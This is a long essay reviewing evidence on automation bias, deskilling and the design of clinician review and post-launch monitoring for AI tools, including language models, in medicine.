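*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in which researchers planted errors in GPT-4o's advice to half of the 44 physicians. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult the model's recommendations or ignore them. The errors were in three of the six recommendations, and the other half of the physicians got all six unaltered.

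*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the altered cases. A woman of 55 had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsened during the day, and her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable muscle disorder. The altered advice proposed ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and cited a muscle test that did not appear in the case. A physician could have caught the error by looking for the test.

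Physicians who had the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 20. Their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. Half of their advice was sound, so the loss in the cases with flawed advice was probably about twice the average. About 70% of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

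The trial had no group working without a model, so some of the loss may come from the lack of correct advice rather than from being misled. A physician who could not have diagnosed the woman's illness alone would score badly after receiving wrong advice, even without trusting it. The trial also can't show whether the training helped, because everyone received it.

Bihorac reports that in an American study, 457 clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI system. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the system had used recovered little of the lost accuracy.

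Experience only partly protects clinicians from accepting wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. A model that is usually right builds trust in much the same way over months of ordinary work.

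*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's. They also adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate, whichever source they believed the advice came from. Labelling advice as "written by AI" may therefore do little to make a reviewer more careful. Equal trust is reasonable only if the two sources are equally reliable, and physicians may adopt bad AI advice as readily as good.

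### Does an explanation help?

Developers often show the model's reasoning so that clinicians can judge it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two images. The radiologists worked either without a model or with GPT-4's answer in one of three formats, assigned at random.

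| What radiologists saw | Model's own accuracy | Gain over no model (points) | Followed correct diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, with brief reasons | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

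The ranges appear because Spitzer and colleagues counted correct and incorrect explanations separately. Only the 12.2-point gain was clearly more than chance.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot and correct the model's errors. Their figures do not really support this, since radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation, though they followed more of the correct ones. The model was also more accurate when it reasoned in steps, which accounts for some of the gain. The reasoning made no significant difference when the researchers looked only at cases where all three formats of the model's answer were equally right or equally wrong, but this excluded cases where it might have mattered most.

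The list of five had the worst effect, perhaps because readers assume a long list is complete and don't think of a sixth possibility. But the figures for wrong diagnoses come from only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, and the cases the model got wrong in the list format may have been harder.

The experiment also shows that rejecting a wrong answer is easier than finding the right one. Radiologists who saw the reasoning rejected about 70% of the model's wrong diagnoses. Had they replaced all of these with correct ones, their accuracy would have been about 87%. But every group scored below the model alone, which was 80% accurate, so these radiologists corrected at most about half of the errors they rejected. In a clinic, rejecting a wrong answer is still useful if the physician then orders a test or calls a colleague. An approval screen should therefore offer "not sure,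 find out more" as well as "accept" and "change".

### Do people and software do better together?

Emanuel and colleagues base much of their case for autonomous AI on an analysis of 106 experiments from many fields. In it, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, compared people alone, software alone and the two together. To put different tasks on one scale, they used

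g = (average score together − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

A g of about 0.2 is conventionally a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| People and software together, compared with | g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever did better alone | −0.23 |
| People alone, in tasks where people did better | +0.46 |
| Software alone, in tasks where software did better | −0.54 |

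The software helped people, but on average people and software together did worse than the better of the two alone. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations, as in human authorisation.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with one team's experiments, which used equally accurate software for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the software 73% and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the software again 73% and the two together 90%. This is probably because people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the software is wrong.

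The pattern has persisted with newer software. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People working with AI had an effect size (g) of +0.53 compared with people alone and −0.35 compared with whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some individual results may be wrong. Combinations did better when people and software handled different parts of the task. This was only a correlation, but it supports having the model collect the facts for a bleeding-risk score and the physician decide about the drug, rather than having both make the whole decision.

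Physicians can improve on poor advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Physicians who saw a plain recommendation chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, whereas following every recommendation would have given 31.8%. Those who saw a less prescriptive form of advice chose the best treatment in 42.9%. Sivaraman and colleagues think that weak advice prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment. An error rate of about two thirds is far above any plausible break-even point, so this result is compatible with the losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found where software performed better than people.

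### The case for removing the physician, and the replies

Medical Economics reports that Emanuel and colleagues argue that having a human correct AI's errors is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". The formula shows how that could happen. As models improve, their error rate e falls and clinicians have fewer errors to catch, but they still overturn some correct answers. If a model were perfect, review could only add errors, and the final error rate would equal o, the rate at which clinicians overturn correct answers.

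Their evidence includes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that physicians working with AI did not outperform AI alone. They also cite "algorithm aversion", a tendency to distrust software's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About three quarters of studies on the subject find this aversion, and it is strongest among experts. This fits poorly with the recent finding that internal medicine faculty adopted AI's advice as readily as a specialist's. Ignoring good advice is still a real problem, as the rejected red alerts in Kenya showed.

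By 2017, chess programs playing alone had surpassed the best teams of humans and programs. The analogy to medicine is limited because a chess program has complete information about the board, whereas a clinical model may not receive the pathology report.

This is the strongest reply, because missing facts raise the model's error rate in practice. Suppose a model is wrong in 5% of complete written cases, and a decisive fact is missing from the record in 4% of the cases it would otherwise get right. Its error rate in the clinic is 8.8%. With the earlier values of c and o, review would lower this to 7.6%, even though it raised the same model's error rate on the written cases. Review would probably lower it further, since the clinician may know the missing fact. But this reply works only if she has met the patient or read something the model did not, so it gives little support to having a physician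 approve drafts from the same record the model used.

The commentary *In AI we trust?* replies that AI cannot take responsibility for its recommendations and that companies will not want to while a physician makes the final decision. Somebody must answer to an injured patient, but that does not mean a physician has to approve every item. A hospital or manufacturer could accept liability for an autonomous system, much as the American Medical Association wants developers to do. Accountability is a good reason to name a responsible person, but being responsible does not mean that person will catch errors.

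Some decisions have no correct answer until somebody knows what the patient wants. The invented 78-year-old might accept a higher risk of stroke to avoid another stomach bleed. If a physician changes the model's plan for that reason, a study that scores her against a guideline would wrongly count her as overturning a correct answer. A model could ask about preferences too, so this is a stronger reason to ask the patient than to have a physician approve the result. Many patients also want a physician involved. University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* reports that patients were much more comfortable with AI under human oversight, and that the AI's performance also mattered to them.

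According to Epocrates, Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology because AI alone has not reliably outperformed physicians there. GPT-4 outperformed the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, but the experiment used quiz cases with selected images, while a working radiologist has to search an entire scan.

The argument for removing approval is therefore strongest for narrow tasks with a clear right answer, where the model has every relevant fact and clinicians' c and o put the break-even point above the model's error rate. A hospital that hasn't measured c, o and the model's error rate can't know whether that error rate is above or below the break-even point. In the meantime, it can try to design the approval step to raise c and lower o.

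### Should the clinician answer first?

Bihorac reports that W. Michael Brode, writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, advises clinicians to form their own assessment before consulting AI and asks developers to design software that gives them the chance to do so.

The evidence so far is disappointing. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* describes an experiment in which 48 physicians judged whether recorded heart sounds were normal while an AI system grew steadily less reliable. One group classified each sound and stated their confidence before seeing the AI's answer, and the other group saw it first. According to Bihorac, answering first did not improve overall accuracy. The trial that compared the order of opinions in written cases also found no significant difference.

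Having the clinician answer before she sees the model's answer also lets the hospital measure how the model affects her decisions. If the software stores her first answer, the model's answer and the final decision, the hospital can later count how often she corrected the model and how often she gave up a correct answer because of it. The software has to hide her first answer from the model, because the model might repeat it back to her. The extra step takes time, so a clinic might require it for a new diagnosis in an emergency department and skip it for a routine letter.

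### Visible sources and feedback

Sources let a clinician check a claim, but the CORA experiment suggested that they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Explanations carry the same risk. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a model's explanations contained errors but still made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses.

Explanations made no significant difference overall in the analysis of 106 experiments. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same studies, checking whether participants were told the right answer after each case. When participants got explanations without this feedback, human and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When they got both, the combination tended to do better (g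 = +0.30), though the data were also compatible with a small loss. People presumably need to find out when an explanation was misleading before they can learn to recognise other misleading explanations.

Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback in any of their experiments, and none randomly assigned it, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. Still, the typical clinician is in the worse position, because she sees the model's reasons and approves the decision but often never learns whether the diagnosis was right. A hospital could send her the later biopsy result or the patient's final diagnosis, along with the advice she accepted or rejected.

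### Directing attention with tiered alerts

A clinician who checks every answer equally spends most of her effort on correct ones and has many chances to overturn them by mistake. Suppose separate software checks the 2,000 answers from the model with a 5% error rate and flags 80 of the 100 errors, along with 200 correct answers. If the clinician reviews only those 280, again catching 65% of the errors among them and overturning 5% of the correct answers, 58 answers (2.9%) end up wrong, compared with 6.5% when she reviewed everything and 5% with no review.

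*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea in a trial of 72 physicians with AI training. Each physician worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average from three other models, each from a different family. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

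This is the best evidence for any of the design choices, but the trial's conditions were favourable. Researchers had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's advice, so nothing in particular would lead the other models to make the same mistakes. When a model errs by itself, perhaps because the case is misleading or the record incomplete, other models may well make the same mistake, producing a green light. Half the trial's cases also contained errors, which makes a warning far more useful than it would be in a clinic where one answer in 50 is wrong. Qazi and colleagues introduced the general accuracy figure and the light together, so the trial can't separate their effects.

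A green light can also encourage the clinician to stop reading, and a hospital that requires her to approve every item cannot openly tell her to do that. The hospital could ask for a brief check of the drug, dose and allergies on green items and a full review of the others, then audit a sample of the green items for missed errors.

### Time for review and limits on volume

Clinicians need time to read a draft in order to catch its errors, but researchers do not appear to have randomly assigned them different review times or daily limits when approving a language model's work. Participants in the radiology experiment could take as long as they liked, and the planted-error trials that set a time limit gave every participant the same limit.

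Hospitals therefore have to set their own limits, starting from

drafts per session = time set aside / time a careful check takes

If a careful check of a prescription renewal takes 90 seconds, a clinician can check 20 in half an hour. A manager can find out how much time to allow by giving several clinicians drafts with known errors and 30, 60, 90 or 120 seconds to check each one. The time allowed should be near the point where more time stops increasing the number of errors they catch. Clinicians would probably catch fewer errors at the end of a long shift than in this test.

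If each reviewer is limited to 20 cases a day, the 21st patient has to wait. A limit therefore makes most sense where a day's delay is harmless, and least in an emergency department, where the hospital would need more reviewers instead.

### What a second reader should do

The benefit of adding a second reader depends on who can change the answer. Suppose each reader catches 65% of errors and overturns 5% of correct answers, and their mistakes are independent.

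| Rule | Final error rate, 10% model | Final error rate, 5% model |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 8.0% | 6.5% |
| Two readers, either can overturn | 10.0% | 9.9% |
| Two readers, both must agree to overturn | 6.0% | 3.1% |

If either reader can overturn an answer, they catch 88% of errors but wrongly change nearly 10% of correct answers. If both must agree to overturn it, they catch only 42% of errors but wrongly change almost no correct answers. Under this second rule, the second reader needs to see only the answers that the first wants to change, which is 160 of 2,000 for a model with a 5% error rate.

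*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* suggests that disagreements between clinicians and software deserve another look. Clinicians diagnosed ear images, then saw a suggestion from image-reading software. In the 499 assessments where the software disagreed with their first diagnosis, they accepted its suggestion 395 times and were right in 95.9% of those cases. They rejected it 104 times and were right in only 31.7%. Some of those images may have been hard for everyone, so a second reader might not have corrected every error.

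The calculation only justifies testing the agreement rule, because two physicians from the same department often share blind spots. The rule could also be dangerous if it delays a warning. A physician who thinks the model has prescribed a blood thinner to a bleeding patient should be able to stop the order immediately on her own. She would need a colleague's agreement only to replace it with a different treatment.

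### Planting test errors

A hospital can measure c directly by putting known errors among the drafts that clinicians review. For example, one renewal in 200 might contain an impossible dose. If the clinician signs it, the software blocks the order and displays a message explaining that it was a test and what she missed.

With 20 planted errors, the measured share that clinicians catch could be off by more than 20 percentage points. Narrowing the margin to 10 points either side takes about 90 planted errors. A department can reach that number by pooling its clinicians' results, but five planted errors are too few for a manager to judge one physician.

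The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. A clinician can spot an impossible dose without reading the record, so the test should include errors she can catch only by reading it, such as a missing allergy or a headache that the draft wrongly treats as routine. It should include omissions too. Because a clinician could do well on planted errors by rejecting everything doubtful, specialists should also check a sample of her changes to real drafts to estimate o.

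Researchers have planted errors to measure oversight, as in the Pakistani trial and the simulation in which physicians missed two thirds of faulty message drafts. It is not known whether planting errors regularly makes clinicians better at catching real ones. Berger and colleagues' findings on feedback give some reason to expect it, provided that clinicians learn the result immediately. Planted errors also add drafts to a queue that may already be too long, and if the software that should block them fails, a deliberately wrong prescription could reach a patient. A hospital should first try the practice on copies of old cases.

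## Keeping clinicians' skills and checking the system after launch

Planted errors show what share of mistakes clinicians currently catch. That share could fall over the years if the software takes over the work that taught clinicians to recognise mistakes. A physician who notices that a chatbot never asked the invented 78-year-old about her eyesight probably learned to spot such omissions by questioning patients herself.

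Even a modest decline in clinicians' skills would matter. In the earlier example, the model was wrong 10% of the time, and a clinician who caught 65% of its errors lowered the error rate to 8.0%. If she caught only 50%, the rate would be 9.5%, barely better than the model alone.

### Losing a skill, never gaining it, or learning it wrong

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes three risks, which it credits to Berzin and Topol. Deskilling is losing an ability the clinician already had. A physician who has relied on summaries for years may become slow at finding an old stomach bleed in a long record. Never-skilling is failing to develop an ability because the software does the work that would have built it, which could happen to a trainee who has never written a note unaided. Mis-skilling is learning a bad habit from the model. A trainee who sees the same panel of blood tests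 in plan after plan may begin to order it for everyone.

A doctor who has lost a skill may regain it through practice, but one who never learned it needs teaching. A doctor who learned a wrong habit may feel confident and see no reason to ask for help. Experienced physicians can also lack skills, because nobody has seen every illness often enough to recognise it.

### Detection in Polish colonoscopies

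The best-known evidence of deskilling concerns image-analysis software, not a language model, that marks possible growths on colonoscopy video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres switched it on or off according to the date, so the researchers could compare unassisted procedures from before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The main measure was the share of procedures in which they found at least one cancer or adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

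| Period | Colonoscopies | Adenoma or cancer found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unassisted detection fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software's prompts become less focused without them.

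Other explanations are possible. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which tends to lower detection, and more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The researchers adjusted for both but did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. Poland had also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first three months to 1,382 in the next three. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. Detection rates also fell most at the two centres where they had initially been highest, as one would expect if those initial rates had been high partly by chance.

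*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But the average fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the detection rate, which weakens the objection. The number of advanced adenomas, which matter most, stayed the same. Detection with the software on was also below the original 28.4%. That difference could be chance, but a change in patients or workload would lower both later detection rates.

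Two other studies found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using similar software. It counted the procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
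|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment, neither group's odds of detection changed significantly between the first and last phases. For experienced doctors, the data are compatible with anything from a 24% decrease in those odds to a 12% increase, so a small loss remains possible. The Polish study estimated a 31% decrease, though for a different measure. The result for inexperienced doctors is less certain because three of the seven performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

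In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a Japanese hospital. Doctors' unassisted detection did not decline, and those who had started with high detection rates kept improving. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring but points out that the research team included the software's developers.

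Together, these studies make a large loss of skill in colonoscopy seem less likely than the Polish result alone did. They provide little evidence about language models, because colonoscopy software marks a spot on a video that the doctor can inspect in seconds, whereas a language model may do the reasoning and write the conclusion.

### What clinicians can do once the model is gone

A trial that measures performance only while the tool is available cannot detect deskilling. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose measuring several effects separately. In an invented example, clinicians diagnose these shares of cases correctly at the same point in a trial:

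| Clinicians | Correct |
|---|---|
| Never had the tool | 70% |
| Using it for the first time | 80% |
| Still using it after six months | 78% |
| Used it for six months, now without it | 65% |

An ordinary trial would report a gain of 8 points, from 70% to 78%. The loss of skill appears only in another comparison:

skilling effect = result without the tool after a period of use − result of those who never had it

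Here it is 65 − 70, or −5 points. To estimate it, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning clinicians to start and stop using the tool at different times, with some using it throughout and others never. The colonoscopy studies had no group of doctors who never used the software, so they could not fully separate its effect from other changes over time. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice, and only 51 dealt with changes in users' behaviour.

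No published trial appears to have tested how well clinicians diagnose unaided after using a language model for a long time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, which covers research up to August 2026, identified only the Polish study as direct evidence on skill retention. It omitted the Norwegian and Japanese studies, so it may have missed other studies too.

The 2026 rheumatology trial illustrates the gap. In it, 34 medical students used ChatGPT-4o and another 34 used only conventional resources. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports that the students with ChatGPT were right more than twice as often as the others, and slightly more often than ChatGPT alone (77.5% compared with 71.6%).

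In one of the three cases, however, students did worse after consulting ChatGPT. The patient was a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, and 73.5% of the students in the ChatGPT group diagnosed her correctly before they consulted it. ChatGPT usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, which by definition begins before the age of 16. Afterwards, only 52.9% of the students had the right answer, and 38.2% gave the juvenile disease. Two students already knew enough to doubt the suggestion, so they asked ChatGPT about the age limit and kept their correct diagnosis.

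Before students used ChatGPT, the more confident ones were more often right. Afterwards, confidence and accuracy were unrelated, so students had less idea which of their answers to check.

These results all describe performance with ChatGPT available. Nobody tested the students later without it, so it is unclear whether they learned some rheumatology, learned nothing, or learned to give the wrong diagnosis to young women with arthritis. The researchers could have found out by testing both groups on new cases a few weeks later, without a model.

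A trial of a different task did include such a test. *The effectiveness of large language models in medical AI research for physicians* (2025) describes 64 junior ophthalmologists who had two weeks to complete a project on software that identifies cataracts. Of those with ChatGPT-3.5, 87.5% finished, compared with 25.0% of those without it. After a two-week break, 41.2% of the successful ChatGPT users completed a new project without a model. Some had evidently learned from the experience, but most could not repeat their success. The follow-up was probably small, since 41.2% fits 7 of 17 people, and the task was research rather than patient care.

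The strongest evidence that AI assistance can weaken later performance comes from outside medicine. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people. AI improved participants' performance on tasks such as mathematics and reading, but once it was removed, they did worse and were more likely to give up. The trials can't show whether a physician with 20 years' experience would respond the same way.

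### Which skills are worth keeping?

In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that clinicians may lose some skill at one task as they practise it less and turn their attention to others, much as people did when calculators arrived. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the software is absent or wrong.

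With AI scribes, it makes sense to preserve the skills physicians need for checking drafts. A physician needs to know what belongs in a note, but she doesn't need to type quickly. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance separately with and without AI, and schedule periods of routine work or simulation with the software off.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, such an audit would need about 820 unassisted procedures in each period. A hospital could therefore assess a department this way, but not an individual doctor. If the software helps patients, switching it off for an audit deprives them of that help, which the hospital can avoid by using old or simulated cases.

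### Training new doctors alongside a scribe

Writing a note teaches a trainee to decide which facts matter, commit to a diagnosis and explain her plan. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large language models in emergency medicine education* that emergency notes reflect diagnostic reasoning and planning as well as recording care. If a scribe drafts every note, the trainee may get less practice in these skills, although she may also be able to give the patient more attention.

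A clinic could combine the scribe with deliberate practice:

1. Before a trainee gets the scribe, she writes notes unaided until her supervisor is satisfied with them.
2. After that, she writes her leading diagnosis, the main alternatives and the plan in a few lines before she opens each draft. The software should hide the draft until she has done so.
3. In one session a week, she writes complete notes herself. The scribe still records, with the patient's consent, and she compares the two versions afterwards.
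4. Her supervisor regularly gives her a draft with a missing fact and a false one, and asks her to find both using the transcript.
5. Every few months, she works through new cases without a model, and the supervisor compares her results with her earlier ones.

People who train doctors support the components, but there is little evidence for them from trials. In a letter published alongside one by van de Sande and colleagues, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend structured assessments and sessions without AI for endoscopy trainees. *Augmentation or erosion?* also suggests that trainees list possible diagnoses before consulting a model and periodically practise without one, but acknowledges that nobody has measured how this affects their diagnoses. Teaching trainees about AI is not enough, since physicians with 20 hours of such training still followed planted errors.

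Language models can also provide practice by playing patients. Fan and colleagues describe how this lets a trainee rehearse taking a history from someone with a rare emergency. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* found one trial of a language-model patient, and it reported a very large improvement in clinical skills. Nine trials of language models as personal learning aids, with 609 students in total, found a moderate average benefit that could be due to chance. Their results varied so much that a new trial could plausibly find anything from serious harm to a large benefit. How a trainee uses a model may matter more than whether she has one, and a simulated patient at least requires her to ask the questions herself.

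### Monitoring the tool after launch

Individual clinicians may not notice that a tool performs badly. Hundreds of American hospitals used Epic's sepsis model, an older prediction tool, before independent researchers evaluated it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a check of 38,455 hospital stays then found that the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Each clinician saw one alert at a time and could not judge the overall error rate.

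A hospital therefore needs somebody to collect results across patients, starting before launch.

| What to do | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Before launch, measure errors in clinicians' own work and how well they perform unaided | The months chosen may be unusual, as they may have been in Poland |
| Each month, check a random sample of drafts and signed versions against the recording or record | Reviewers miss errors, especially omissions, and small samples miss rare ones |
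| Record how often clinicians edit drafts or override advice | A low rate can mean good drafts or inattentive signing |
| Compare error rates by age, sex, ethnicity and language | Some groups will be too small to judge, and the measure itself may be biased |
| Re-test each new version on a fixed set of cases before clinicians use it | The average can improve while new errors appear |
| Make it easy to report incidents, and investigate each one | Few reports can mean few incidents or a staff that has stopped reporting |
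| Agree in advance which results will switch the tool off, and who decides | A strict rule reacts to chance, and a lax one never takes effect |

Reviewers should check both the model's draft and the version the clinician signed. Checking the drafts shows how often the model errs, and comparing them with the signed versions shows how many errors the clinician corrected or introduced.

An edit rate cannot replace that check, because it doesn't show how many errors clinicians missed. Suppose two wards each produce 100 drafts and clinicians edit 10 of them, an edit rate of 10%. On one ward, 10 drafts contained an error and the clinicians corrected them all. On the other, 40 contained an error and 30 of those went into the record uncorrected. A high edit rate also proves little, since the edits may change only the style.

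Override rates are also hard to interpret. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that a rate near zero may reflect uncritical acceptance, an accurate model, easy cases or a screen that makes disagreement difficult. A high rate may mean that clinicians are vigilant or that they have alert fatigue. A hospital can tell which explanation applies only by having specialists judge a sample of accepted and rejected advice.

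Comparing patient groups works only if the hospital measures the right thing. The same review describes an American algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting how much they would cost. Less money is spent on Black patients than on other patients who are equally ill, so the algorithm selected too few Black patients even though it predicted costs accurately. In a simulation, predicting illness instead raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. For a scribe, the hospital should compare how often notes omit symptoms or list the wrong medicines for each group, not just how often clinicians sign them. It should also look separately at visits with an interpreter.

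To test an update, the hospital can run the old and new versions on the same 200 cases and count how many errors the new version corrects and how many it introduces. If it corrects 12 and introduces 8, its accuracy has improved by 2 percentage points, but clinicians have no experience of the eight new errors and may not know to look for them. The hospital should keep the cases secret from the vendor and add recent ones so that the set doesn't become outdated. The new version can then run on live cases, with its output hidden from clinicians, before it replaces the old one.

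Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, but they can't provide an error rate. At the Brussels hospital, clinicians rated fewer than one answer in a hundred after launch. A rise in reports may be a good sign if it follows a reminder to report. Legal claims arrive later than incident reports. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for England's health service, had received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

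### What 300 clean notes can prove

Suppose reviewers check 300 randomly chosen notes and find no serious error. If the true rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)^300. The usual upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 1.0%

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of notes. In a clinic that writes 40,000 notes a year, a true rate of 1% would mean 400 notes with a serious error.

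| Notes checked, none with a serious error | The true rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If only 30 of the 300 notes came from visits with an interpreter, the hospital would learn little about those visits from the sample and would have to deliberately check more of them. The calculation also holds only if reviewers find every serious error. If they notice only half, the limit for 300 notes doubles to about 2%.

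Checking 300 notes at ten minutes each takes 50 hours. A clinic could spread the work over a year at 25 notes a month, but it would be slow to notice a new fault. If an update introduced an error into 5% of notes, there would be a 28% chance that a month's sample included none of them. It makes sense to check more notes in the weeks after a launch or an update and fewer once the results are stable.

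### When to switch it off

The switch-off rule needs an error threshold that an acceptable tool will not reach too often by chance. Suppose a hospital accepts a serious error in 0.5% of notes, checks 300 notes a month and pauses the tool if it finds four or more errors. If the true rate were 0.5%, the hospital would still pause the tool in about 7% of months. If the rate rose to 2%, the hospital would have an 85% chance of pausing it in the first month. Pausing at two or more errors would tend to detect the rise sooner, but would also pause an acceptable tool in more than 40% of months.

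Some errors need a response before the next monthly count. If the software puts one patient's allergies into another's note, the hospital should turn off that function the same day and check every note it could have affected. The person who can turn it off should not be the manager whose budget depends on the time it saves.

Switching the tool off is safe only if clinicians can work without it. A hospital that has filled the saved time with extra appointments may have to cancel some of them if it stops using a faulty AI scribe. To test how well clinicians manage without the software, the hospital can plan a half-day without it every few months and record how many patients they see, how long their notes take and how many errors the notes contain.
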